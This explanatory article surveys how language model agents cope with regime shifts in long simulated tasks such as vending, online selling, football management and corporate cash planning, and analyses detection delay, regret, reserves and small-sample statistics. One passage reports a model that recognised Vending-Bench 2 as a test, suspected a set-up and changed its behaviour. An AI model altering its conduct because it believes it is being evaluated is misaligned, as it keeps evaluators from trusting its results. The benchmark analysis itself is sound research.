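# How language model agents cope with regime shifts in long-horizon simulated environments

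## What a regime shift is and how a simulated test of agents works

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools to act in an environment step by step, receiving the results as it goes. Since 2025, researchers have given such agents long simulated jobs, such as running a vending machine business for a year, managing a company's cash for eleven years, or keeping the buses on a city route evenly spaced through a working day. In many of these simulations, conditions change partway through. For example, demand may fall or traffic may get heavier, and a strategy that used to earn money can start losing it. A regime is a period in which the same rules link actions to results, and a regime shift is an abrupt change from one regime to another.

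*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents that do well under fixed rules and clean inputs often do worse in real use, because real conditions change and an agent sees only part of them. In a simulation, researchers can choose the day a change happens, repeat it with different models, and compare each agent's earnings with those of a perfectly informed agent.

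### The agent loop, the harness and written memory

A run is a loop. The agent receives an observation as text, such as yesterday's sales, the cash balance and an email from a supplier. It reasons in writing about what to do, then calls a tool by writing a command in a fixed format, such as an order for forty cans of cola or a new price. The simulator carries out the command, works out the consequences and returns them as text, and the loop starts again.

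The model only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, does everything else. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long agent tasks, includes in the harness the control loop, the sealed-off space where tools run, the layer that reads and writes memory, and the logic for retrying after errors. The survey finds that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A score on a long simulation therefore depends on both the model and the harness, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor.

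The model's weights usually stay fixed during a run, so whatever the agent learns about its simulated world has to reach it as text. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes this as adaptation through context alone. The context window limits the length of that text and is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million for a model released in September 2026.

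Long simulations produce far more text than that. A run of the vending machine simulation in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), built at the company Andon Labs, takes more than 20 million tokens, so a window of a million holds about a twentieth of it. Its successor covers a full simulated year and, according to the research group Epoch AI, takes many millions of tokens. By day 200, the record of day 30 is no longer in the agent's window.

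Harnesses deal with this in several ways. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes compaction, in which the model summarises its past context and continues from the summary, and context editing, which removes old tool results. The agent can also keep files of notes. When Anthropic had a model run a real shop in its office, it gave the model a note-taking tool for balances and cash-flow projections, because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the context window. How much notes help depends on the model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that access to a file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's.

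So on day 200 the agent works from a note it wrote months earlier, such as "weekend sales double, order on Thursdays". If the rules have changed since, the note is wrong, and the agent may no longer have the sales figures behind it to check. Run and Ding consider this the central difficulty. More context usually means more evidence when the rules are fixed, but after a shift the agent must work out which parts of its context still apply.

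### What counts as a regime shift

The idea has a compact mathematical form. Hu and Wang (2026), in *LongBusBench*, a simulation of bus control, write the rule that moves their world from one step to the next as

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *P*( · | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *ξ*ₜ)

The simulator draws the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁, from probabilities *P* that depend on four things. The current state *s*ₜ includes where the buses are and how many people are waiting. The agent's action *a*ₜ is to hold a bus at a stop for some number of seconds. The regime *z*ₜ represents the prevailing demand, traffic and capacity, and *ξ*ₜ is random variation from outside. A regime lasts as long as *z* stays the same, and a regime shift is a jump in *z*.

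This idea predates language models. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) traces it to Choi and colleagues, who in 1999 modelled a changing environment as a small set of hidden modes. One mode is active at a time, the environment switches between modes at random, and each mode needs its own policy, or rule for choosing actions.

A regime shift differs from both noise and gradual drift. In the formula, noise is variation in *ξ* while *z* stays fixed, as when an ordinary month has one bad day. In gradual drift, the regime itself changes slowly and continuously. In the simulations of *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), for example, the hidden variable follows something like a noisy sine wave, so there is no single day on which the old rules stop applying.

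An agent's own actions also change its environment. Holding a bus alters the gaps between buses and the queues at later stops, and a shop that spends its cash on stock has less to spend tomorrow. In both cases the state changes under the same rule. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with obstacles that move one cell at every step. The scene changes each time, but this is not a shift because the same rule produces every scene. A shift would occur if the obstacles started to move two cells at every step, or at random.

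To an agent that runs a shop, all four can look alike at first, since each can arrive as a week of lower takings.

Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes in the rule for the next state from changes in the reward rule, the way the environment turns its state into observations, the starting conditions, and the machinery that turns the model's policy into actions. In a company simulation, the scoring formula might change, the sales report might start to arrive a week late, or the agent's own software might be updated. They warn that coping well with one kind of change is no evidence of coping with another, so a paper that calls an agent "adaptive" after a single test may be claiming too much.

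### Kinds of shift

An announced shift comes with a message, such as "new tariffs apply from Monday". With an unannounced shift, the agent must infer the change from its results, as in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), where a hidden rule changes and the agent can detect it only through worse performance. Run and Ding caution against treating success on the two as the same ability. An agent that responds well to an announcement has mostly shown that it can read and follow instructions. They make a similar distinction for changes that happen between runs, when the agent starts afresh with a clean description of its task. The agent then never has evidence from the old and new regimes in the same context, so it doesn't face the hard part of the problem.

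Some shifts are permanent and others recur. Hu and Wang run their buses for one hour in regime A, four hours in regime B and three more in A, without telling the agent when the regime changes. An agent can discard the old rules after a permanent shift, but it should set them aside for later if the old regime will return.

The cause of the shift also matters. An outside shift comes from conditions beyond the agent, like the downturn that arrives around months 40 to 60 of the 132-month company simulation in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026). Researchers call such change passive when the agent's past actions don't influence it, and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) finds that most earlier methods assume this. An adaptive shift comes from other parties who learn and respond, such as a rival that cuts its prices after the agent has taken its customers.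 A short list of hidden modes fits this case badly because, as *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) points out, the number of possible modes becomes enormous when the environment includes everyone else's strategy. Those strategies may also change constantly.

### What the agent cannot see

In nearly all of these settings, the agent works under partial observability. It gets indirect and incomplete signs of the true state, and usually no direct sign of the regime. For example, it may see sales but never the underlying demand.

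Sometimes an agent's first observations look the same after a regime shift. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left of a room 70% of the time and has a camera that shows the correct side. After the shift, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" in 70% of its starts, so those first images can't reveal the change. Once the agent moves, however, the picture moves the wrong way.

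An agent's own choice of actions can also keep it from noticing a change. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) studies changes that do not affect anything the agent observes under its current policy, so the agent can detect them only by acting differently. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) gives the simplest case, an agent that only waits and so has no grounds to conclude that two situations would respond the same way if it acted. The remedy is a probe, an action taken to learn how the environment works rather than to earn reward.

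### A shop with two policies

For example, a shop runs for 100 days and can follow either of two policies. Policy A earns 100 a day through day 60, then loses 20 a day. Nobody announces this change. Policy B earns 60 a day throughout.

| What the agent does | Total after 100 days | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps A throughout | 5,200 | 3,200 |
| Keeps B throughout | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| Switches from A to B after day 20, on a false alarm | 6,800 | 1,600 |
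| Switches from A to B five days late | 8,000 | 400 |
| Switches right after day 60, with perfect knowledge | 8,400 | 0 |

Dynamic regret, the last column, is the reward lost compared with a policy that always knows the current regime. It is calculated by subtracting what the agent earned each day from what the best policy for that day would have earned, then adding up the differences. Run and Ding prefer it to a comparison with the best fixed policy, which can overstate how well an agent did. The best fixed policy here is B, which earns 6,000. The agent that fell for a false alarm earned 800 more than B, but 1,600 less than it could have earned with the best policy for each day.

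The detection delay is the time between a shift and the agent's recognition of it. Each day of delay costs the shop 80, the gap between losing 20 and earning 60. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines a false alarm as declaring a change before it has happened. A false alarm costs the shop 40 for each day between the agent leaving A and the shift, so a delay of 20 days costs as much as switching 40 days too early.

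An agent cannot eliminate both late detection and false alarms, because real takings are noisy. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates this with a stream of data that changes at sample 500. One alarm threshold detects the change 60 samples late, or about two months if the samples are daily. A more sensitive setting raises a false alarm at sample 112.

An agent can also recognise the change without acting on it. It might write on day 62 that sales have collapsed and still be running A on day 80. Run and Ding therefore propose a separate measure, recovery time, which is the time from the shift until average reward returns to a chosen fraction of the perfectly informed policy's reward.

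By day 60, policy A has made 6,000 and policy B 3,600. A's early profits hide its later losses for a while, and the two totals don't draw level until day 90, at 5,400. A test that stopped at day 80 would still rank A first, by 5,600 to 4,800. The length of a run can therefore decide which agent seems more capable, and a total taken before the shift is no evidence of how an agent copes with it.

An agent that follows policy B earns 60 on both day 60 and day 61, so it doesn't notice the shift. Likewise, an agent that switches to B after the false alarm on day 20 can't tell from its reports that A still earns 100. It would have to return to A for a day to find out, which would gain 40 over B if A still works and lose 80 if it doesn't. If the old regime returned for the last 20 days, an agent that had switched to B at the right time but never tried A again would miss another 800.

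A language model agent may keep A for all 100 days, the worst result in the table, for different reasons. It may overfit to early rewards, seeing the losses but giving them too little weight because A's average over the whole run stays above B's 60 a day until day 90. It may favour a short-term measure, such as this week's cash, over the real objective. Suppose that moving to B costs 1,000 once. The move repays itself in under two weeks, but in the first week the shop loses 580 by switching and only 140 by staying. Or the agent may miss the change altogether. The final score is 5,200 in each case, so finding the cause requires looking at what the agent checked, wrote and did during the run.

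## How the simulations make conditions change and score the response

A simulation can help tell these causes apart only if its designers built in a change worth responding to and recorded more than the final score. Several of the best-known simulations contain little change, but they are still useful because they show how long runs go wrong when the rules stay the same.

### Vending-Bench, a largely stable world

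Vending-Bench gives an agent $500 and a vending machine. The agent looks for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson used a language model to generate three fixed numbers for each product: a reference price, a normal level of sales, and an elasticity, which measures how far sales fall as the price rises. The simulator multiplies normal sales by factors for the weekday, the month and the weather, then adds random noise, so revenue varies even though the rule that produces it never changes.

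The original Vending-Bench stopped after 2,000 messages, regardless of how many simulated days had passed, and scored the agent's net worth. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance, and the agent's instructions include this. Its suppliers are also less dependable. According to Andon Labs' page for Vending-Bench 2, some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries can be late, and trusted suppliers can go out of business. Customers can also demand refunds. Losing a supplier is a small regime shift, because an order that used to bring stock no longer does. Customer demand still depends on the weekday, season, weather and price, so most of what an agent learns in the first month stays true all year.

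Scores have risen quickly. In February 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged a net worth of $2,218 on the original Vending-Bench, and one person who tried it for five hours reached $844. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted in late September, reports results on Vending-Bench 2. GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 made only $9,235.

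All the models in the 2025 test had runs that went badly wrong. Typically, an agent read a delivery date in an email, tried to stock the machine that morning before the goods had come, and treated the resulting error as a crisis. The test had no regime shift that could explain these failures. The context window was a possible explanation, because the harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens. Backlund and Petersson therefore compared the average day each model's window filled up with the average day its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window filled on day 51, and its sales stopped on day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro's sales stopped on day 25, long before its window filled on day 111. Across the nine models the correlation was 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not be the whole explanation.

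I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

The correlation is based on nine averages, and it rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. For three of the Gemini models, the context window filled and sales stopped within a week of each other. Sonnet is more informative, because its sales stopped 51 days after its input stopped growing. But once the window is full, the harness drops the oldest messages, so a breakdown weeks later could still happen because the agent had lost information. The data are evidence against a general collapse as soon as the window fills, but they don't rule out forgetting as a cause of later breakdowns.

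If agents can derail even when conditions are stable, then a run that derails after a shift may not have derailed because of the shift.

### Five ways to build in a change

The simplest method is a calendar of events with fixed dates. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts ten shocks and eight sales promotions into a simulated year of online selling. The agent reads about a shock on the day it starts and about a promotion roughly a week ahead. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a cross-border shop, gives the agent more advance information. Festival dates are public, and signs appear before the market events, though some of these signs are false. A careful agent can use them to prepare, but an agent that acts on every sign will buy stock for events that never happen.

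Designers can also replay economic history. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes StockBench as a replay of real markets in which the agent's trades never move prices. EnterpriseArena, the cash-management simulation in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, takes its company through an eleven-year economic cycle, and Business Arena bases its trade shocks on real changes in US–China tariffs. The agent is meant to see only the past, but a model may have read about the period in training and recognise what comes next. Fan and colleagues gave their promotions invented names because a model that recognised China's largest shopping festival could set prices from memory.

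A model may also already know how an invented environment works. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, describes a year in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test. It recalled from the published paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a normal level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a set-up. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. A published list of possible shocks gives a model some advance notice, which doesn't seem to have helped in this case.

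Some changes happen gradually. In Business Arena, the agent has to judge whether buyers' interest in a product is rising or falling, and it can consult Google Trends search data, which arrive with a lag. In FM-Bench, where the agent manages a football club, players decline with age, but the age at which the decline begins is hidden and every scout's estimates have a permanent bias. Seasonal patterns are different if the agent can look them up. In E-Commerce Bench, a busy November is part of the known rules because the agent can request exact monthly demand figures.

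Other parties can also respond to what the agent does. In FM-Bench, a rejected bid raises the seller's hidden asking price, and repeated dealings with one club make that club more expensive. Vending-Bench Arena places several agents' machines at the same location, which leads to price wars, whereas CoffeeBench tests one model at a time against fixed reference agents. In E-Commerce Bench, each supplier leaves the market after a hidden number of completed orders, between 10 and 20, so the suppliers the agent uses most leave first. The timing of such changes depends on the agent's own choices, so a calendar could not list them in advance.

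Finally, AdaExploreBench and LongBusBench swap a hidden rule without notice. Because the designers know exactly when the swap happens, they can directly measure how long an agent takes to detect it.

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests nearly the reverse. Its agents handle requests for a payments company whose 789 documents include both current and outdated rules, with the dates and products each rule applies to. The rules changed before the task began, and the documents describe the change. An agent that fails here has chosen the wrong rule when the right one was available, rather than missed a change in noisy sales figures.

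### A year of online selling in E-Commerce Bench

E-Commerce Bench simulates a Chinese marketplace over the 365 days of 2026. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and can run up to four shops at once, chosen from twelve types. It researches products, bargains with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Each working day has 600 minutes, and both looking things up and taking action use up that time. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, and writing to suppliers takes 30.

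The agent pays for stock immediately, but the revenue from a sale is held in escrow for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then withdraw it. The run ends if the account is overdrawn for ten consecutive mornings. When the context reaches 120,000 tokens, the harness removes the oldest parts, but the agent can keep up to 20 notes that remain available afterward.

A fixed formula sets demand for each product:

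expected sales = *β* · *φ* · *w* · *m* · *σ* · *ε* · *ρ*

Here *β* is the normal daily volume for that category and *φ* is the response to the agent's price. The remaining factors represent the weekend (*w*), any promotion the shop has joined (*m*), the month (*σ*), the day's event (*ε*) and the shop's reputation (*ρ*). Two capacity limits then reduce the result. A demand shock is a sudden change in *ε*. During a four-day winter storm in January, demand for food doubles, while demand for fashion falls to 30% of its usual level and demand for sports goods to 20%. New orders also take 2.5 times as long to arrive. Three of the ten shocks affect only deliveries. In May, for example, the closure of a logistics hub makes every new order take five times as long to arrive.

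The news never gives the size of a change in demand, and it gives the length of the delivery delay in only three cases, so an agent has to work out the size of a shock from its own sales. It can build up stock for a promotion, but it can prepare stock for a shock only by keeping spare stock all year. The news of November's raw material shortage is no guide at all, because the data include a rise in costs that the code never applies. An agent that expected higher prices and bought early would gain nothing.

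The shocks in E-Commerce Bench last three to seven days each, 57 days in total, and the old conditions always return, so the benchmark tests how agents handle short disturbances. An agent may lose less by ignoring a four-day storm than by rebuilding its whole strategy around it.

Fan and colleagues ran 18 models for five simulated years each. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1,431,000, Claude Fable 5 with ¥805,000, and Qwen3.5-Plus with about ¥1,100. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. The scoring covers total assets, bargaining, fraud avoidance, solvency, profit per tool call, returns caused by the agent's pricing, and learning, but none of these measures isolates the response to a shock.

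The only analysis of events concerns promotions. Models that signed up for more promotions ended richer, and Fan and colleagues conclude that neglect of events explains none of the failures. This doesn't seem to follow, because the same correlation would appear if neglecting promotions lost them money. It could equally appear because a prosperous shop has more stock to promote. In either case, signing up for a promotion announced a week ahead is very weak evidence of how an agent reacts to an unexpected typhoon.

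The record of tool calls provides some indirect evidence. Seven of the ten shocks changed demand, but nine of the 18 models used the tool for changing prices fewer than three times a year on average, so they can't have repriced their existing stock for most of the shocks. Whether this hurt their results much is unknown, because nobody ran the same year without the shocks.

The timing of a bankruptcy can be misleading about its cause. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, during the January storm. But bankruptcy requires ten overdrawn mornings, so their accounts had been overdrawn for about a week before the storm began. A Qwen3.5-Plus run lasted through the storm, a factory fire and a flu outbreak before it ended in May. Fan and colleagues trace its collapse to two days of heavy buying in January. The stock didn't sell, and daily storage fees rose from ¥74 in late January to ¥426 in May.

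The learning measure depends on the lowest price a supplier will accept for a given product. This price stays the same all year, so an agent that remembers its best deal can start the next deal from that price. Yet 16 of the 18 models did worse on repeat orders than if their own past prices had come in random order. The exceptions were Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, the latter from the team that built the benchmark. A low score in a changing environment may therefore partly reflect a failure to use information that stays the same.

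### Football clubs, cross-border shops and payments

FM-Bench runs for 20 simulated years, with 340 to 400 decision points. Each decision point starts a new conversation, and the agent's plans carry over only through a notebook it writes. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models and compared them with two scripts and six people playing for the first time. A script that reads the game's hidden state scored 95.5, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.9, and a sensible script without hidden information scored 17.1. Two of the six people lasted the full 20 years, scoring 74.6 and 60.0.

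The results also confirm that which model wins can depend on the length of the run. In one of the game worlds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led after five and ten years but finished twelfth, and the ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking.

In Business Arena, 15 models finished with average net worths between $20,856 and $188,488, and 51% of all runs lost money. The best strategy written by human experts earned more than twice as much as the best model. It updated its demand estimates as sales came in and used only information that the agents could also obtain, which makes it a fairer standard than a script with access to hidden data.

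In YC-Bench, an agent runs a startup for a year, in about 500 steps, with clients who follow fixed rules. Wang and colleagues report that taking notes in a scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success.

BizAgentBench consists of 50 separate tasks. To pass one, an agent must reach the goal, obey the rules at every step and avoid prohibited side effects. Claude Opus 5 passed 64.0% and GPT-6 Sol 61.3%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal in 42.0% of its runs but passed only 32.7%. In four runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the account fell below its required reserve but ended above it, so checking only the closing balance would have missed the breach.

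| Environment | Horizon | Type of change | Scoring | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | 2,000 messages | Almost none | Net worth | One person, one run |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 365 days | Supplier failures and delays | Bank balance | Other models |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | Calendar of shocks and promotions; suppliers who leave | Total assets and six other measures | Opening stake |
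| FM-Bench | 20 years | Market and rivals that respond | Trophies, club value and squad value | Four scripts; six people |
| Business Arena | A long series of trading days | Shifts in demand, costs and tariffs, with true and false signals | Net worth and measures of skill | Expert-written strategies |
| BizAgentBench | 50 separate tasks | Rules replaced before the task | Goal, process and side effects | Reference solutions |

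### Separating adaptation from general skill

An agent that bargains well makes money before and after a shift, so it may finish with a high balance without having adapted. The most direct way to control for this is a paired run, in which the same agent also runs in the same world without the shift. The difference between the two scores is the adaptation gap.

The gap has to be read together with the scores themselves and with what a well-informed baseline would lose, as the shop from the previous section illustrates. Without a shift, policy A would earn 10,000 in 100 days. An agent that switches to B five days after the shift earns 8,000, so its gap is 2,000. But even a perfectly informed agent would earn only 8,400, because less can be earned after the shift. Of the 2,000, 1,600 was therefore unavoidable and 400 came from switching late. An agent that keeps A has a gap of 4,800, of which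 3,200 was avoidable. An agent that follows B from the start earns 6,000 with or without the shift, so it has no gap and looks perfectly robust, although it never adapted.

E-Commerce Bench would suit such pairs well. Its market is deterministic, so two runs with identical actions end with exactly the same amount of money, and its shocks are calendar entries that researchers could delete. For an even closer match, researchers could copy a single run just before the shift, including the agent's context and notes, so that both agents have the same history. One copy would then continue under the old rules and the other under the new ones.

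FM-Bench comes closest to a paired comparison. Each model played once against fixed scripted rivals and again in an "Arena" with the other models as rivals. Claude Fable 5 came first in both, but its score fell from 90.9 to 76.3 and its transfer offers rose from 0.5 per season to 4.6. Kimi K2.6 fell from 88.5 to 39.7 and dropped from second place to ninth, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from ninth to third. The Arena rivals were also stronger than most of the scripts, the two settings used different game worlds, and the Arena result comes from a single run. The contrast therefore does not isolate the effect of a market that adapts, although Wang and colleagues say it does.

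A second useful variant discloses the change to the agent. Suppose an agent sticks with A throughout when the shift is hidden. If it moves to B as soon as it is told that A has stopped paying, it had failed to detect the change. If it still sticks with A, it failed to revise its plan or to carry out the revision. Success in the disclosed version proves little by itself, as Run and Ding caution, but comparing the two versions shows where the fault lies.

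A recovery curve lines up all runs on the day of the shift and plots average earnings for each day before and after it. In the shop, the agent that switches late drops from 100 to −20 for five days and then climbs to 60. The agent that keeps A stays at −20, and the agent that always follows B earns 60 throughout. Ideally the shift falls on a different date in each run. In E-Commerce Bench the dates are fixed, and the March factory fire overlaps with a spring sale, so an average over runs would mix their effects. Once bankrupt runs drop out, the average covers only survivors and can rise without any agent having recovered, as Fan and colleagues note of GPT-5.5's curve.

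The test needs one script that is given the current regime, to show how much an agent could have earned, and another that ignores the shift, to show whether ignoring it reduces earnings. In the shop, the difference between them is 3,200. If it were close to zero, the score could not reveal adaptation, however many models were tested. Pan and colleagues apply a similar check in Business Arena, where they compare the intended use of each mechanism with neglect and misuse.

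### How little a few runs prove

Long simulations are expensive, so most studies run each model only three to six times. Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, avoided bankruptcy in one of its five years in E-Commerce Bench. This suggests a survival rate of 20%, but the true rate could be very different.

The exact 95% interval contains every true rate *p* under which the result would not be too surprising. At the lower end, the chance of one or more survivals in five runs is only 2.5%:

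1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.5%

At the upper end, the chance of one survival or none is 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 72%

One survival in five is therefore compatible with an agent that almost always fails and with one that usually succeeds. Five runs without a bankruptcy are compatible with a true bankruptcy rate of up to 52%. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt twice in five runs and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but if both had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 44% of the time. These intervals also assume that the world stays the same, and a different calendar of shocks would add more uncertainty.

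Five runs per model are enough to distinguish the average money made by GPT-5.6 Sol (¥1,431,000, with a standard deviation of ¥314,000) from that made by Claude Fable 5 (¥805,000, with a standard deviation of ¥188,000). The effect of a single shock on one agent is probably much smaller than the gap between two models, and so far harder to detect amid this much variation between runs.

Pairing runs also makes the comparison between conditions more precise. If scores have variance σ² and each condition has *n* separate runs, the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/*n*. If the runs are paired and their scores have a correlation of *r*, the variance falls to 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*n*. With a correlation of 0.8, five pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 25 separate runs in each condition.

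## Keeping reserves for a downturn or a new hazard

The shop with two policies can lose 20 a day for 40 days and still switch afterwards, because nothing in that example ends the run. In many company simulations, the run ends when the agent's cash runs out. An agent that correctly recognises a change may therefore still be unable to respond if it didn't set aside enough beforehand.

### How large a reserve has to be

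Suppose a company loses $1 million a month during a 20-month downturn. Without outside money, it needs $20 million when the downturn starts. It needs less if it can raise funds, but each request has only a 30% chance of success, and the money takes one to six months to arrive. The company takes three months to notice the downturn and then makes one request a month. One successful request covers the rest of the downturn.

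The reserve it needs is

*R* = *b* · min(*L*, *D* + *n* − 1 + *d*)

Here *b* is the monthly loss, *L* the length of the downturn, *D* the months before the first request, and *d* the longest delay before money arrives. The number of requests, *n*, depends on how safe the company wants to be. For a 95% chance that at least one request succeeds, *n* is the smallest whole number for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 5%, where *p* is the chance that a request succeeds. If *p* is 30%, the chance of eight failures in a row is 5.8% and the chance of nine is 4.0%, so *n* is 9. The ninth request goes out 11 months into the downturn, and the money may take another six to arrive, so the company needs $17 million.

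| Change to the example | Reserve needed |
|---|---|
| None | $17 million |
| The company notices the downturn at once | $14 million |
| Money always arrives after one month | $12 million |
| Half of all requests succeed | $13 million |
| One request in ten succeeds | $20 million |
| The company loses $2 million a month | $34 million |

Perfect detection saves only $3 million here. Fast detection matters more when the reserve is small, but it doesn't always prevent bankruptcy. Suppose the company has only $6 million, and every delay from one to six months is equally likely. It goes bankrupt 31% of the time if it sends requests from the start of the downturn, and 73% of the time if it starts three months late.

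Raising money before a downturn is much easier if investors are more generous in good times. If 80% of requests succeed then, two requests give a 96% chance of at least one success.

### Eleven years of a lending company's cash

EnterpriseArena, the simulation in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, puts an agent in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers, an average loan of $10,000 and no debt. Each month the agent can make a limited number of tool calls to look things up, and must then take exactly one action: close the books (which updates the company's accounts), request funds, or pass. The agent's conversation resets every month, and only its saved notes carry over.

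The chance that a request to raise money succeeds is a market factor multiplied by a company factor. For new shares, the company factor is 0.75ⁿ, where *n* is the number of earlier successful share sales, so each success cuts the chance of the next by a quarter. For loans, the factor falls once debt exceeds half of equity and reaches zero when debt is about 1.17 times equity. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. The amount requested doesn't affect the chance of success, so a few large requests work better than many small ones.

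The run ends with a score of zero if cash falls below zero. Otherwise, the final score is

score = 5 · revenue over the last 12 months + final cash − $5,000 · number of tool calls

The latest version of the study covers 23 models in four harnesses, and 15.4% of the runs survived all 132 months. The first version covered 11 models in one harness and reported 16%. The similar rates make it less likely that a single poor harness explains the low survival rate, although a pooled figure could hide one combination of model and harness that does well. The latest version traces the failures to what agents observed, when they acted and how much money they requested.

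The detailed results below come from the first version, whose models are all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Most models had five runs.

| Player | Runs that survived | Average funds raised | Months passed without action | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 100% | $207.1 million | 2.3% | $152.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $92.4 million | 58.4% | $78.8 million |
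| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $61.9 million | 82.9% | $26.1 million |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $73.0 million | 82.4% | $29.2 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $31.3 million | 69.5% | $20.0 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | $26.7 million | 60.9% | $16.1 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $25.9 million | 94.8% | $16.0 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $1.7 million | 99.1% | $0 |

Four other models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Mixtral 8x7B, never survived. The reported 16% survival rate seems to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the other ten models survived eight of their 50 runs. Gemini's 50% survival rate also can't come from five runs. Qwen3.5-9B accounts for four of the eight survivals.

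The size of each funding request seems to matter more than the number of requests. Llama 3 8B used 17% of its actions on requests, more than any other player, but raised only about $6 million per successful request. Qwen3.5-9B raised about $24 million per successful request, and the two professionals about $69 million. Total funds raised are harder to interpret because a company that survives longer has more time to raise money.

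### Two ways to run out of money

The researchers describe one failed run each by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B. In its first month, GPT-5.4 found that loan growth had used $52.1 million over the past year, while operations had brought in only $170,000, and it recognised that the company might soon need funds. It then ran a forecast with the default settings, which showed cash doubling to $30.6 million within a year, and dropped the concern.

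Cash rose to $40.3 million in month 24, when the company was in a strong position to raise more, but GPT-5.4 kept choosing not to. Cash fell to $1.9 million in month 34, recovered to about $15 million by month 52, and ran out in month 59. In month 58 the company had $0.55 million left, but GPT-5.4 called its cash healthy and quoted the previous month's $6.3 million. Even a correct reading would probably have come too late, because the company lost about $5 million in its last month. New money would have had to arrive within a month, and only one in six successful requests is that quick.

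GPT-5.4 also misjudged how raising money for a reserve would affect its score. It noted that the score counts revenue and cash, then decided to avoid both debt and new shares, although the scoring formula deducts nothing for either.

In months 1 to 17, Qwen3.5-397B ran 25 cash-flow forecasts and checked market data 20 times but never requested funds. From month 18 it planned for monthly growth of 3%, and its forecasts remained consistent with that plan even as the loan book shrank from $29.3 million to $27.5 million. It did not request emergency funds until month 33, when it had $261,000 left, and the company went bankrupt before any money arrived.

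Neither agent had a rule for when to raise money. In the example with a monthly loss of $1 million, the rule might be to always keep at least $17 million in cash. The agent could then decide when to raise money by checking its balance, without knowing whether a downturn had begun.

### Whether the downturn caused the failures

The researchers found that most failures came between about months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from favourable to adverse, and concluded that the agents had not prepared for the change. The two runs they describe don't fit this explanation well. Qwen3.5-397B went bankrupt in month 33, before the turn, and GPT-5.4 had already fallen from $40.3 million to $1.9 million by month 34. The five models that never survived lasted 38 to 50 months on average, with standard deviations of 11 to 15 months, so many of their runs must have ended before month 40.

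Gradual drift in gross margin, which is built into the simulator, may also cause some failures. Margin takes a random step each month, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the steps accumulate, as the published formula suggests, margin will typically have moved by more than 12 points after 40 months, whatever the economy does. A weak company could therefore fail even in a stable economy. Paired runs without the downturn would show how many failures the downturn caused.

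The economic history is also the same in every run, although the company's luck varies across a model's five runs. Interest rates, share prices and the other outside indicators follow real data from January 2015 to December 2025. Months 40 to 60 correspond to May 2018 through January 2020, so the pandemic crash of early 2020 comes just after them, when many of the companies are already bankrupt. A model's survival rate could be quite different if the downturn came in month 10 or never came.

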